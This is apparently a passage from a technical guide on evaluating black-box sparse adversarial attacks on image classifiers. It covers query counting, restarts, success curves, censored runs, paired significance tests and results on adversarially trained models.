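Counting errors are larger when an attack submits queries in batches. In the untargeted patch tests by Croce and colleagues, the reinforcement-learning attack TPA ran for up to 25 steps and tried 400 candidates in each, so it could use up to 10,000 queries. Counting each step as one query would give only 25. If candidate 7 in a batch of 400 succeeds, the attack has still used 400 queries, because it submitted the whole batch before seeing the result. A program that submits candidates one at a time could stop after seven, but it would run more slowly.

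Some evaluators also process many original images in parallel and leave an image in the batch after the attack has succeeded on it. Later queries for that image take computing time but should not be included in the number of queries to first success, so the counter needs a separate total for each original image.

The success check needs no extra query when the attack has just queried the image it intends to return. In Sparse-RS, for example, the answer that gives a negative margin also proves success. Methods that average over many points may need another query. *Consensus-based optimization for closed-box adversarial attacks and a connection to evolution strategies* (Roith, Bungert and Wacker, 2026) describes one such method, the natural evolution strategy. It scores random points around a centre and uses the scores to move the centre, but never queries the centre itself. With 50 points,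 a step uses 50 queries, or 51 if the attack also tests the centre. The paper covers attacks that may change every pixel slightly, but queries are counted the same way for sparse attacks.

Croce and colleagues did not count such checks for JSMA-CE with estimated gradients, which makes one after every ten counted queries. Its budget of 10,000 counted queries is therefore 11,000 in total. The omission favoured JSMA-CE, so it does not weaken their conclusion that Sparse-RS did better.

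After the attack, an evaluator may submit all the final images again to confirm the result. This is worth doing because it catches programming errors, but these queries count toward the evaluation and not the attack.

A failed run does not always use its whole budget, because some attacks, such as TPA, can give up early. In the targeted patch test on VGG, which had a limit of 50,000 queries per image, TPA averaged 29,934 queries with a success rate of 5.1%, while LOAP with estimated gradients averaged 44,134 with a success rate of 23.9%. TPA's lower average is not evidence of greater efficiency, since it also succeeded much less often. The log should therefore record whether each run succeeded, reached the limit or gave up.

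### Restarts and random seeds

A restart runs the attack again on the same image with new random choices. If an evaluator allows 20,000 queries per run and 50 restarts, meaning 50 runs in all, the query budget is

$$N = 50 \times 20{,}000 = 1{,}000{,}000 \text{ queries per image.}$$

The attack uses the full million queries only on images that survive every run. Suppose the cat photograph survives 11 runs of 20,000 queries each, and the attack breaks it 3,000 queries into the twelfth. The attack has then used 11 × 20,000 + 3,000 = 223,000 queries. Reporting only the successful run would give 3,000, about 1/74 of the true total.

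Restarts can greatly lower measured robust accuracy. If each run has a 2% chance of breaking an image and the runs are independent, the chance that at least one of 50 succeeds is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%. The lower robust accuracy after 50 runs is a better estimate of the model's worst-case robustness, but a poor estimate of its robustness to an attacker who has only 20,000 queries.

Repeating an experiment with several random seeds looks the same in code as giving an attack several tries at each image, but it can serve a different purpose. Vo and colleagues ran BruSLeAttack with ten seeds and calculated a separate success rate for each to see how much luck affects a 500-query attack, so the query budget N remains 500. If they had counted an image as broken whenever any of the ten runs succeeded, N would have been 5,000.

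If an evaluator tries three settings on every image and keeps the best result, the query count includes all three runs. Similarly, the count for an untargeted attack built from nine targeted ones, one for each wrong class in CIFAR-10, includes the queries from all nine.

### Models that give different answers to the same image

Some defences add random noise to each submitted image before classifying it, so the same image can receive different scores. Submitting an image again therefore provides new information and counts as a new query. Vo and colleagues tested one such defence, Random Noise Defense, with a limit of 5,000 queries. With 100 changed pixels, BruSLeAttack left 42.6% of images correctly classified on the defended model, compared with 1.0% on the undefended model.

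An attacker can reduce the noise by averaging several answers per candidate, but the attack can then test fewer candidates with the same budget. With ten answers per candidate, 5,000 queries cover 500 candidates, and the random error falls only by a factor of about three. If the current image's score was low by chance, the attack will also reject swaps that are real improvements. Scoring the current image again each round avoids this but doubles the number of queries per round.

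Randomness can also produce false successes. Suppose the model misclassifies each of the attack's current images only 1% of the time. Over 500 queries, the chance of at least one wrong answer is more than 99%. BruSLeAttack's printed loop stops as soon as the model returns the target class. This rule suits a deterministic model, but with a randomized one it can count a chance error as a success. An evaluator could instead submit each final image 100 more times and require, say, 50 wrong answers. If the attack continues when an image fails this test, the 100 queries count toward its budget because they guided the search.

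### Costs shared by many images

Some attacks spend queries before they reach the first image that counts towards the result. Assigning those queries to one image would be arbitrary, and leaving them out would make the attack look too cheap. Let F be the fixed cost in queries, $q_j$ the number of queries spent on image j, and n the number of images attacked. Then

$$\text{total} = F + \sum_{j=1}^{n} q_j \qquad \text{and} \qquad \text{average per image} = \frac{F}{n} + \bar{q},$$

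where $\bar{q}$ is the average of the $q_j$. A report should give F and $\bar{q}$ separately, because a reader may have a different number of images in mind.

RLGPA shows why this matters, because its planner keeps its training from one image to the next. The 40 training images with which Zhou and colleagues cut the median number of changed channel values from 165 to 23 would cost 80,000 queries at 2,000 each, the limit in their main CIFAR-10 test. If each later image also uses 2,000, the averages are:

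| Images attacked after training | Share of the fixed cost | Average queries per image |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 4,000 | 6,000 |
| 100 | 800 | 2,800 |
| 1,000 | 80 | 2,080 |
| 10,000 | 8 | 2,008 |

When attacking 20 images, a fair comparison gives an attack without training 6,000 queries per image. With 10,000 images, training adds very few queries per image. If the attack without training needs 3,000 queries per image to reach the same sparsity, the trained planner uses fewer queries in total after 80 images, because it saves 1,000 queries on each.

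If the planner keeps learning during the test and the evaluator reports every image, all the queries appear in the $q_j$ and F is zero. But the order of the images affects the results, because the planner is untrained at the start. The evaluator should report the order and repeat the test with a different one.

A universal patch is the opposite extreme, because the number of queries used to find it doesn't depend on how many images it is applied to. Patch-RS uses three million queries to find one patch, which is 6,000 per image over 500 images and three per image over a million.

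Using a surrogate model may require no queries to the target. In one comparison, Croce and colleagues made patches from 1,000 gradient steps on a surrogate, with 200 images in each step, and sent nothing to the target during the search. That computation belongs in a separate column. If the attacker trains the surrogate on the target's outputs, however, each output counts as a query, so labelling 50,000 training images this way adds 50,000 to F.

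Tuning an attack on the target model takes a one-time set of queries that papers rarely count. Croce and colleagues tried nine values for the starting size of the swaps on VGG and used grid searches to tune several competing attacks, but they don't report how many queries this took. Their results imply that about 375 of the 500 images were correctly classified at the start. With a mean of 737 queries at k = 50, one pass over those images takes about 276,000 queries, and nine passes at a similar mean would take about 2.5 million. An outside attacker would have to make those queries or tune on another model.

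For an evaluator who owns the model, a bigger concern is that tuning on the test images biases the comparison toward the most heavily tuned attack. Tuning on separate images avoids this. Evaluators should also give each attack a similar tuning budget and report it.

### Schedules tied to the budget

One long run cannot always replace several shorter ones, even when every query is counted correctly. Running Sparse-RS with N = 10,000 and reading off its success rate at 1,000 queries gives a different result from setting N = 1,000, because the attack scales its swap schedule to fit N. The table shows how many pixels it swaps per step in the untargeted ImageNet setting with k = 200.

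| Queries used so far | Pixels swapped, N = 10,000 | Pixels swapped, N = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 30 | 15 |
| 300 | 12 | 6 |
| 500 | 10 | 5 |
| 900 | 10 | 3 |

By query 900, the short run is making small changes while the long run is still making large ones. The long run's success rate at 1,000 queries may therefore be lower than Sparse-RS would achieve with a limit of 1,000. On easy images it may instead be higher, because larger early swaps may find a solution sooner.

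The versions for patches and frames also depend on N. After 1,000 queries of a 10,000-query run, Patch-RS can still shift a patch by up to 151 pixels in each direction on a 224-pixel-wide image. At the end of a 1,000-query run, that limit is close to zero.

BruSLeAttack's published schedule depends only on the round number, so the first 1,000 rounds are the same in a short run and a long one. If the code follows that schedule, an evaluator can get the results for every smaller budget from one long run.

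The best setting for an attack can depend on the query budget, though. Vo and colleagues compared starting rates of 0.03 and 0.05 in targeted attacks with about 100 pixels on 500 pairs of image and target class. After 2,000 queries, the higher rate had succeeded on 12.0% of pairs and the lower rate on 10.2%. After 10,000 queries, the lower rate was ahead, with 41.4% against 40.4%. These gaps are only nine pairs and five pairs, so they could be due to chance. Even so, an evaluator who picks the best rate for each budget needs a separate run for each.

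Running Sparse-RS on the same images with N = 1,000 and N = 10,000, then comparing the success rates at 1,000 queries, tests whether the schedule matters for a particular model. Several seeds are necessary because the runs diverge once their swap sizes differ, even if they start from the same random pixels. With 500 images, each additional short run uses at most 500,000 queries, a tenth of the maximum for the long one. If the difference is no larger than the variation between seeds, the whole curve can be plotted from the long run. Otherwise, a separate run is necessary for each budget.

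When an attack can be restarted, its total query budget is also an incomplete description of it. Fifty runs of 20,000 queries and one run of 1,000,000 have the same total, but Sparse-RS searches differently in each case. With k = 200, the single run swaps 30 pixels at a time for its first 5,000 queries, while each shorter run does so for only its first 100.

### Reporting checklist

Another evaluator can reproduce the count, or convert it to a different rule, if the report gives:

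- **Query budget:** the limit per image, with restarts written out, as in "50 runs × 20,000 queries = 1,000,000".
- **Start of the count:** the number of initial samples, the cost of finding a starting image, and whether N includes them.
- **Batches and checks:** the number of candidates per step, and any success checks outside N.
- **Outcome for each image:** the total queries used across all runs, and whether the attack succeeded, reached the limit or gave up.
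- **Schedule:** the budget that set the swap schedule, the query at which the run stopped, and whether each reported budget had its own run.
- **Seeds:** the number of seeds, and whether the result is an average or counts an image as broken if any seed succeeded.
- **Randomised models:** the number of answers per candidate, and the rule for confirming a success.
- **Fixed costs:** queries spent on tuning, training a surrogate or training a planner, separate from the average per image.
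- **Learning between images:** what the attack carries over, the order of the images, and when the evaluator reset it.
- **Other resources:** any surrogate model, and any photographs of the target class that the attack needed.

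## Comparing the query efficiency of two attacks

Two evaluators can take the same query logs, summarise them differently and disagree about which attack is more efficient. Take an invented test on 100 images with a query budget of N = 10,000. Attack A breaks 60 images, using 100 queries on each, and fails on the other 40. Attack B breaks the same 60 images, also with 100 queries each, and then breaks 30 more with 4,000 queries each. B matches A on every image that A breaks and beats it on 30 others. Yet the mean number of queries per successful attack is 100 for A, while for B it is

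$$\frac{60 \times 100 + 30 \times 4{,}000}{90} = 1{,}400.$$

The mean query count over successes makes B look 14 times less efficient than A because A's mean covers only the easy images, while B's also includes 30 hard ones. An attack can also lower this mean by giving up early. If B stopped every run after 1,000 queries, it would succeed on 30 fewer images and its mean would fall to 100.

### The success curve

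The success curve avoids this problem by keeping all the images in view. It plots the share of images that an attack has broken after q queries:

$$S(q) = \frac{\text{number of images with } T_i \le q}{n},$$

where n is the number of images and $T_i$ is the number of queries the attack needs to break image i. The curve never falls, and it stops at N. A's curve jumps to 60% at 100 queries and stays there. B's curve makes the same jump and then a second one, to 90%, at 4,000 queries. B's curve is never below A's, so B is at least as good at every query budget up to 10,000. If the curves had crossed, the better attack would depend on the budget.

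A logarithmic query axis usually makes the plot easier to read. Sparse-RS broke half of the images on an undefended VGG network within 88 queries, which would take up less than 1% of the width of a linear axis that runs to 10,000.

These are the usual summaries for the invented case:

| Summary | Attack A | Attack B |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate at N | 60% | 90% |
| Mean over successes | 100 | 1,400 |
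| Median over all images | 100 | 100 |
| Mean on images both attacks break | 100 | 100 |
| Mean with failures charged at N | 4,060 | 2,260 |
| Area under the success curve | 0.594 | 0.774 |
| Queries to break 50% of images | 100 | 100 |
| Queries to break 80% of images | not reached | 4,000 |

The median over all images is the point where the success curve reaches 50%. It needs no assumption about failed runs as long as the attack breaks more than half of the images. But it doesn't reflect anything after the halfway point, and in this case the attacks differ only after that point. On harder tasks, there may be no median to report. When Vo and colleagues ran targeted attacks on an ImageNet ViT, changing about 200 pixels, BruSLeAttack succeeded in 49.0% of cases within 10,000 queries, so we know only that its median is more than 10,000. A median over successes would give a number here, but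 it has the same flaw as the mean over successes.

The mean query count over images that both attacks break compares the attacks on the same images and shows whether one needs fewer queries on easy images. It leaves out every image that only one attack can break. Calculating it requires each attack's query count for each image, because the success curves don't show which images each attack broke.

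Charging each failed run N queries keeps all the images in the average. The area under the success curve, divided by N so that it lies between 0 and 1, contains the same information:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \min(T_i, N) = N \times (1 - \text{area}).$$

For A, this gives 10,000 × (1 − 0.594) = 4,060. A report therefore needs only one of the two figures. Both mix speed with success rate, so the success rate at N should always appear beside whichever one is reported. For example, an attack that breaks all 100 images with 4,060 queries each has the same mean as A, which is much faster on 60 images but fails on the other 40.

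Reading a curve of success rate against queries horizontally gives the number of queries an attack needs to reach a fixed success rate. Two attacks with similar success rates can differ substantially in this number. On STL-10, with a limit of 50 pixels, BruSLeAttack had succeeded in 92.6% of targeted attacks after 3,000 queries and Sparse-RS in 89.6%. By linear interpolation between the published points, BruSLeAttack reached 90% after about 2,100 queries and Sparse-RS after about 3,200, so BruSLeAttack needed about a third fewer.

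Where the curves are nearly flat, the same method exaggerates small differences. In untargeted attacks on the ImageNet ViT with 100 pixels, BruSLeAttack reached a 90% success rate after about 3,200 queries and Sparse-RS after about 3,800. After 4,000 queries, their success counts differed by only one image out of 500.

### Runs that reach the limit

A censored run is one that reaches its query budget without success. When attack A fails on an image after 10,000 queries, the evaluator knows only that it would have needed more, if it could succeed at all. Recording such runs as 10,000 queries therefore understates the number needed, and excluding them ignores the images hardest for the attack.

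When each failure is counted as N queries, the mean also depends on the query budget N. For Sparse-RS on VGG with k = 50, the mean is 737 queries with failures counted as 10,000, and about 509 over successes alone. If the budget had been 100,000 and the attack had succeeded on no more images, the first mean would have been about 2,900. Means from papers with different query budgets are therefore not comparable, even when both papers count failures this way.

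The choice of N can also reverse a ranking. Attack C is slower than A and breaks 90 images with 3,000 queries each. The table compares the two by success rate and by mean number of queries, counting each failure as N queries.

| Query budget, N | Attack A | Attack C |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 60%; 460 | 0%; 1,000 |
| 5,000 | 60%; 2,060 | 90%; 3,200 |
| 10,000 | 60%; 4,060 | 90%; 3,700 |

C has a higher success rate than A at budgets of 3,000 queries or more, but a lower mean only at budgets above 8,800. C is the better choice for someone who wants the lowest robust accuracy within 5,000 queries, while A is better for someone who has to pay for each query and needs only a few adversarial examples.

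Real attacks also cross in this way, as SparseEvo and RLGPA did between 2,000 and 5,000 queries in the untargeted ViT test. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* describes another crossing on ImageNet, where an early version of GRS led Sparse-RS at first, then slowed down and fell behind. On one adversarially trained ResNet-50 with k = 50, the early version left 10.0% of images correctly classified after 10,000 steps, compared with 9.5% for Sparse-RS.

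An evaluator should therefore choose N before seeing the curves, based on how many queries a real attacker could make or on the available computing time. Reporting success rates at several budgets also lets readers check whether the ranking depends on the choice of budget.

The Kaplan–Meier estimator, a statistical method for censored data, estimates the share of cases that last beyond a given time. When every run has the same query limit, it equals one minus the success curve. It becomes useful when some runs stopped early for unrelated reasons, such as a computer failure. It does not work for an attack that stops early on images that appear difficult, because stopping is then related to the difficulty of the image. The evaluator should count those runs as failures that used N queries.

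When two attacks have different query limits, one can also appear better only because its limit is larger. *Random Logit Scaling* tests Square Attack against defences that randomise a model's scores, with and without averaging several answers for each candidate image. The attack could take up to 1,000 steps in every case, which allowed 1,000 queries without averaging and 10,000 with ten answers per step. Against a defence that adds slight noise to the input, the success rate was 56.8% without averaging and 82.7% with it.

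Most of the apparent benefit of averaging seems to come from the larger query budget. In the same paper's main test on this model, Square Attack had 10,000 queries without averaging and succeeded on 89.8% of images. Across the six defence settings that appear in both tests, averaging was ahead in only two when both versions had 10,000 queries. The tests used different random samples of images, which could explain the smaller differences but is unlikely to explain the seven-point one.

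### How published comparisons summarise queries

Croce and colleagues report the success rate and the median and mean query counts for Sparse-RS, with each failure counted as N queries. Together these give a fair summary, although they don't show where two attacks' success curves cross. Vo and colleagues instead give success rates at four or five fixed query counts, which are points on the success curve. Their tables avoid averaging over failed runs and let a reader estimate the queries needed for a chosen success rate.

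*Random Logit Scaling* reports the success rate and the mean number of queries over successful attacks. The attacks in the next table change every pixel slightly, but the arithmetic is the same for sparse attacks. The first two rows concern AAA, a defence that alters a model's scores to lead attackers in the wrong direction. The Pendulum version of Square Attack counters this by reversing its search direction whenever it gets stuck. The last two rows show the Bandit attack on an undefended model and on the same model with a defence that multiplies the scores by a random number at every query. The final column is calculated from the other two, counting each failure as 10,000 queries, the paper's limit.

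| Attack and model | Success rate | Mean over successes | Mean with failures charged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square Attack on AAA | 45.8% | 115 | about 5,470 |
| Pendulum version on AAA | 81.4% | 2,946 | about 4,260 |
| Bandit, no defence | 100% | 213 | 213 |
| Bandit, random scaling | 1.56% | 4.4 | about 9,840 |

The Pendulum version needs about 26 times as many queries as the ordinary attack by the mean over successes, but about a fifth fewer when failures are also counted. The mean over successes is even more misleading in the Bandit rows. The defence stopped nearly every attack, but the mean fell from 213 queries to 4.4 because the few remaining successes came almost at once. That mean alone would suggest that the defence made the model about 50 times easier to attack.

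Two success rates may not be comparable, because papers define success differently. *Back in Black* (Mahmood and Rathbun, 2021) surveys 20 black-box attacks and describes each paper's definition with three yes-or-no conditions: whether the classifier must give a wrong label, whether the attack must stay within a fixed number of queries, and whether the altered image must stay within a fixed distance of the original. In its example, on an Inception v3 network, Square Attack has a published success rate of 92.2% and ZO-ADMM has one of 100%. Only Square Attack's rate is subject to a distance limit, so the higher rate doesn't show that ZO-ADMM is stronger. For sparse attacks, the distance limit is the pixel budget. A fair comparison needs the same conditions and the same values of k and N.

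The AttackBench benchmark ranks attacks by a single score. In *Evaluating the Evaluators*, Cinà, Pintor and colleagues use it to test 102 gradient-based attacks on nine networks and two datasets. For each attack and network, it plots robust accuracy against the size of the permitted change. It then builds a best-known curve from the smallest successful change that any attack found for each image. An attack's local optimality depends on the normalised area between its curve and the best-known one, and equals 1 when the two coincide. Its global optimality is its average local optimality over all the networks.

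This measure doesn't require choosing a single limit on the size of the change. Cinà and colleagues point out that an attack can do well at one limit and badly at another, so its success rate at one limit is weak evidence of how it does at the rest. But the horizontal axis of AttackBench's curves is the size of the change, not the number of queries. AttackBench accounts for queries only by setting a budget, which counts both forward and backward passes through the network. An attack that finds its best result after a tenth of the allowed passes gets the same optimality score as one that finds an equally good result at the end. AttackBench can therefore show which attack finds smaller changes within a budget, but its optimality score doesn't measure query efficiency.

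An evaluator could apply the same idea to queries by taking, for each image, the lowest number of queries that any attack needed. In the invented example, the best-known success curve for A and B is B's, and the area under A's curve is 77% of the area under B's. The best-known curve improves whenever someone adds a stronger attack, so such a score is meaningful only alongside the list of attacks compared.

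AttackBench also shows that a measured difference between two attacks can come from their implementations. APGD, a standard gradient attack, had an optimality of 90.9% on CIFAR-10 in one library and 26% in another. Cinà and colleagues trace such differences to details like the number of restarts and the choice of loss.

*Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* reports results for both the official Sparse-RS program and a version that makes the same random proposals inside the GRS program. Compared with the official program, the GRS version failed on 0.3 to 1.3 percentage points more images in five CIFAR-10 tests, and on 0.4 and 1.6 points fewer with two ImageNet models. So if researchers reimplement a rival attack and beat it by one or two points, that is weak evidence that their search is better.

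### Intervals, and why the images should be the same

Even with the right summary and the right programs, one attack may lead because of luck. The test images are a sample, and another sample would give a slightly different result. For a success rate p on n independent images, an approximate 95% interval is

$$p \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

At a 50% success rate, the 95% margin of error is about ten percentage points either way for 100 images, 4.4 for 500 and 3.1 for 1,000. The normal approximation behind these figures breaks down near 0% and 100%. If an attack succeeds on all 500 test images, the approximation gives an interval of zero width, although the attack could still fail on up to about 0.6% of all images. An exact binomial interval handles such cases correctly.

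The formula also assumes that the attacks are independent, which they aren't if several start from the same photograph. Vo and colleagues ran 1,000 targeted attacks on each ImageNet network, using each of 200 images five times. In one setting, BruSLeAttack succeeded in 82.7% of these attacks. Treating all 1,000 as independent gives an interval of plus or minus 2.3 percentage points. If the five attacks on each image always succeeded or failed together, it would be plus or minus 5.2 points. The right figure lies between the two. An evaluator can estimate it with a bootstrap, which draws images at random with replacement, keeps all five results for each, recalculates the success rate, and repeats this thousands of times.

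Separate intervals are a poor way to compare two attacks that ran on the same images. Because an image that is easy for one attack is usually easy for the other, much of the random variation from the choice of images affects both success rates equally. A paired comparison removes this shared variation.

### McNemar's test on the images that only one attack breaks

An image that both attacks break, or that neither breaks, gives no evidence about which has the higher success rate. McNemar's test therefore uses only the images that exactly one attack breaks. Let b be the number that only the first attack breaks and c the number that only the second breaks. If the attacks were equally good, each of these b + c images would be equally likely to fall on either side, like a fair coin. The exact two-sided test asks how often b + c coin flips would give a split at least as uneven as the real one:

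$$p = 2\sum_{i=\max(b,c)}^{b+c} \binom{b+c}{i}\,\frac{1}{2^{\,b+c}},$$

with any result above 1 counted as 1. Researchers usually call a difference significant if p is below 0.05.

A published example shows why the test needs results for each image. Vo and colleagues attacked an ImageNet ResNet-50 that had been adversarially trained against changes with a small $\ell_2$ norm. They used 500 correctly classified images, 5,000 queries and a sparsity of 0.2%, or about 100 pixels. The model still classified 68.4% of the images correctly after Sparse-RS and 66.4% after BruSLeAttack, so Sparse-RS broke 158 images and BruSLeAttack broke 168.

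The approximate intervals, 64.3–72.5% and 62.3–70.5%, overlap almost completely. But that doesn't show that the difference is chance, because both attacks had the same images. The totals fix only the difference between b and c, which is ten. Many different splits would fit:

| Only BruSLeAttack breaks | Only Sparse-RS breaks | p | 95% interval for the lead, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 0.002 | 0.8 to 3.2 |
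| 15 | 5 | 0.04 | 0.3 to 3.7 |
| 20 | 10 | 0.10 | −0.1 to 4.1 |
| 30 | 20 | 0.20 | −0.8 to 4.8 |

BruSLeAttack's ten-image lead is significant only if Sparse-RS broke at most five images that BruSLeAttack missed. The lead would be very unlikely to come from chance if Sparse-RS broke no such images, but it could easily come from chance if the attacks disagreed on 50 images. Vo and colleagues don't report how many images each attack alone broke, so readers can't tell from the totals whether the lead is significant.

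Other experiments give a rough idea of the likely split. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* found that the two programs for Sparse-RS disagreed on 42 of 1,000 image tests, although both made the same kind of random proposals. On a CIFAR-10 model trained against sPGD, GRS and an ensemble containing Sparse-RS disagreed on 124 of 2,000 images. At those rates, 4.2% and 6.2%, there would be about 20 to 30 disagreements among 500 images, and a lead of ten would give a p between roughly 0.04 and 0.10.

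These are different attacks and models, so this is only a guess at the missing numbers. BruSLeAttack also led on this model at the four lower sparsity levels in the same table, by 1.4 to 2.2 points, which makes a lucky run less likely. But the levels probably share the same 500 images, so they aren't five independent tests. The lead is small and probably real. The published totals don't establish this, but a file with the result for each image would settle it.

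Two results in the same GRS paper show that a larger gap between attacks can be weaker evidence of a real difference. The paper compares GRS with sparse-AutoAttack, an ensemble of two versions of sPGD and Sparse-RS that counts an image as broken if any member breaks it. On 1,000 images, against a standard ImageNet ResNet-50 with k = 100, the ensemble led by 0.6 points. It broke 6 images that GRS missed, and GRS broke none that the ensemble missed (p = 0.03). With k = 50, the ensemble led by 0.7 points, but it broke 13 images that GRS missed, and GRS broke 6 that the ensemble missed (p ≈ 0.17).

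McNemar's test compares success at one query budget and ignores speed. A similar test can include speed by counting each image as a win for the attack that broke it with fewer queries and leaving out ties. This test can handle censored runs because an attack that succeeds after 4,000 queries beats one that fails after 10,000. In the invented case, the 60 images that both attacks broke are ties, B wins the other 30 that it broke, and p is about two in a billion. This shows that B is better, but the success curves are still needed to show by how much.

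### Repeating runs and keeping tuning separate

Random attacks also vary between runs, so a second run on the same images can break different ones. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* reports little variation for GRS, as the ten-seed tests did for Sparse-RS. The standard deviations for GRS were 0.2 to 0.5 percentage points on five ImageNet models, with three seeds each. Three runs are enough to reveal a very unstable attack, but too few to measure its variation well. If the results follow a normal distribution, the true standard deviation could be anywhere from half to about six times the calculated one.

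Variation of this size can change the outcome of a significance test. On the standard ResNet-50 with k = 50, the ensemble's lead over GRS was significant for only one of the three GRS seeds. Reporting any single seed would have made the result look clearer than it was.

Two of the four standard deviations that Vo and colleagues report for their ten-seed CIFAR-10 test can't be right. With ten pixels, the success rates ranged from 68.14% to 68.66%. Ten numbers within that range can have a standard deviation of at most 0.27, but the reported value is 0.35. With 30 pixels, the maximum is 0.08, but the reported value is 0.11. The ranges are narrow partly because the test ran 9,000 attacks per seed. Results from a test on 500 images would vary more, because chance successes and failures would average out less.

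Running an attack with ten seeds on each of 500 images gives a more precise success rate for those images, but the extra runs add no information about other images. An evaluator with several seeds can average the results for each image and then compare the attacks image by image. Treating the 5,000 runs as 5,000 separate images can make chance differences look significant.

Tuning an attack on the test images can bias its result enough to make it appear better than the other attack. Suppose an evaluator tries nine equally good settings, and their results vary independently by chance with a standard deviation of one point. The best of the nine will look about 1.5 points better than the average setting.

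*Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* shows how gains can differ between tuning images and new ones. On ImageNet, it chooses the final version of GRS from nine variants using two models and the first 500 validation images, then evaluates it on 1,000 other images. With those two models, the final version was 3.2 and 1.8 points stronger than the earlier one on the tuning images, and 2.3 and 2.8 points stronger on the new images. On three models not used in the choice, the gains were 0.9, 1.5 and 1.6 points. The improvement therefore carried over to new images and models, but its size on the tuning models was a poor guide to its size on the others.

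When two equally good attacks are compared in many settings, about one comparison in 20 will still look significant at the 5% level. The GRS paper compares GRS with the ensemble in 18 main settings, so chance alone could produce about one significant result. It reports nine significant results, too many to attribute to chance, and GRS is ahead in eight of them.

### How many images to use

The number of images needed depends on how often the attacks disagree. Suppose they disagree on 5% of images, with one attack alone succeeding on 3.5% and the other alone on 1.5%, so the true gap in success rate is two percentage points. A paired test then needs about 1,000 images for an 80% chance of a significant result. For a one-point gap with the same rate of disagreement, it needs about 3,900. If the attacks ran on separate samples, with success rates near one third, detecting a two-point gap would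 take about 8,700 images per attack. Running both attacks on the same images and saving the result for each image therefore greatly reduces the number of images needed.

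## Running sparse attacks on adversarially trained models

Adversarial training mainly protects a model against the kind of change used in training. Most public robust classifiers were trained on changes with a small $\ell_\infty$, $\ell_2$ or $\ell_1$ norm (the $\ell_1$ norm is the sum of the absolute differences). A few large pixel changes lie far outside those limits. The table compares the training limits of the CIFAR-10 models that Zhong and Liu tested with the effect of turning black pixels white.

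| | $\ell_\infty$ | $\ell_2$ | $\ell_1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training limit | 0.03 | 0.5 | 12 |
| 1 pixel, black to white | 1 | 1.73 | 3 |
| 4 pixels | 1 | 3.46 | 12 |
| 20 pixels | 1 | 7.75 | 60 |

One white pixel exceeds the $\ell_\infty$ and $\ell_2$ limits, while the $\ell_1$ limit allows four. Vo and colleagues suggest that $\ell_1$-trained models resist sparse attacks well because the $\ell_1$ limit encloses sparse changes. This explanation holds for four pixels but not for the 16 they also tested, which can reach an $\ell_1$ norm of 48, above the limit.

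A change outside the limit used in training won't necessarily fool the model. Training may have made the model less reliant on individual pixels in general, and only testing can show by how much.

### How much robustness carries over

In 2022, Croce and colleagues ran Sparse-RS with k = 24 on two adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks with the same architecture. The figures are robust errors, so a higher figure means a less robust network.

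| What k counts | $\ell_2$-trained | $\ell_1$-trained |
|---|---|---|
| Pixels | 85.7% | 81.0% |
| Channel values | 63.4% | 38.3% |

The $\ell_1$-trained network was only slightly better when $k$ was the number of pixels changed, but 25 points better when $k$ was the number of channel values changed. The difference in norms may explain this. Changing 24 channel values gives an $\ell_1$ norm of at most 24, and about 12 if the values change by 0.5 on average, which is close to what $\ell_1$ training covers. Changing 24 whole pixels can give a norm of 72, because each pixel has three channels.

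Sparse-RS was the strongest attack in the comparison on both networks. Zhong and Liu have since found a gradient attack that does better on $\ell_1$- and $\ell_2$-trained models, so these robust errors are probably too low.

Vo and colleagues tested ImageNet models with 5,000 queries per image. Each cell below gives the share of 500 initially correctly classified images that were still classified correctly under BruSLeAttack. The brackets give BruSLeAttack's lead over Sparse-RS in percentage points. The last column shows results for Random Noise Defense, which adds noise to each input.

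| Pixels | Undefended | $\ell_\infty$-trained | $\ell_2$-trained | Random noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 24.0% (9.6) | 42.2% (1.6) | 88.4% (1.4) | 85.0% (5.8) |
| 40 | 6.8% (6.4) | 24.4% (2.4) | 79.2% (2.0) | 72.6% (9.6) |
| 60 | 2.6% (5.0) | 18.4% (0.6) | 73.8% (2.0) | 61.0% (12.6) |
| 80 | 1.0% (4.2) | 14.8% (1.8) | 69.2% (2.2) | 51.4% (13.4) |
| 100 | 1.0% (3.6) | 11.8% (0.4) | 66.4% (2.0) | 42.6% (14.2) |

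BruSLeAttack leads Sparse-RS by 3.6 to 9.6 points on the undefended model but by only 0.4 to 2.4 points on the two adversarially trained ones. An evaluator who picks an attack for its efficiency on undefended models may therefore gain little from it on adversarially trained ones.

Under BruSLeAttack with 100 pixels, the $\ell_2$-trained model kept 66.4% of its correct classifications and the $\ell_\infty$-trained model kept 11.8%. Their clean accuracies are 57.9% and 62.4%, so their accuracy under attack over all test images would be roughly 38% and 7%.

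### Is it the norm or the strength of training?

Vo and colleagues conclude that the $\ell_2$-trained model is more robust to sparse attacks. This is true of these two models, but it doesn't show that $\ell_2$ training is better by that much in general, because the comparison doesn't hold the strength of training fixed. Limits in different norms have no common unit. An $\ell_2$ limit of 3 would allow three pixels to change from black to white, while a limit of 0.5 wouldn't allow one. The $\ell_2$-trained model also lost more clean accuracy, falling to 57.9% from the undefended model's 76.2%, a possible sign of stronger training.

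The gap is smaller on CIFAR-10. Vo and colleagues tested one $\ell_\infty$ model and one $\ell_2$ model from RobustBench with a budget of 500 queries. When BruSLeAttack could change 16 pixels, the $\ell_\infty$ model kept 26.4% of its correct answers, the $\ell_2$ model kept 43.8%, and a separate $\ell_1$-trained model kept 55.9%. The two RobustBench models differ in architecture and training data as well as in norm.

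Two pairs of models in Zhong and Liu's results come closer to a controlled test. The models in each pair share a network type and a training method, which is PORT for one pair and DM for the other. The figures are robust accuracy under sparse-AutoAttack (sAA).

| Pixels | PORT, $\ell_\infty$ | PORT, $\ell_2$ | DM, $\ell_\infty$ | DM, $\ell_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25.0% | 30.6% | 22.6% | 43.1% |
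| 15 | 13.0% | 13.8% | 11.6% | 22.1% |
| 20 | 6.7% | 4.9% | 5.9% | 10.2% |

The advantage of $\ell_2$ training ranges from 20 points to slightly below zero, and it shrinks as the pixel budget grows. So the norm probably matters, but it is unlikely to account for a 55-point gap by itself. The most likely explanation is a mixture of norm and strength. Training models at several limits in each norm and comparing those with equal clean accuracy would test this directly.

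### Training on sparse changes

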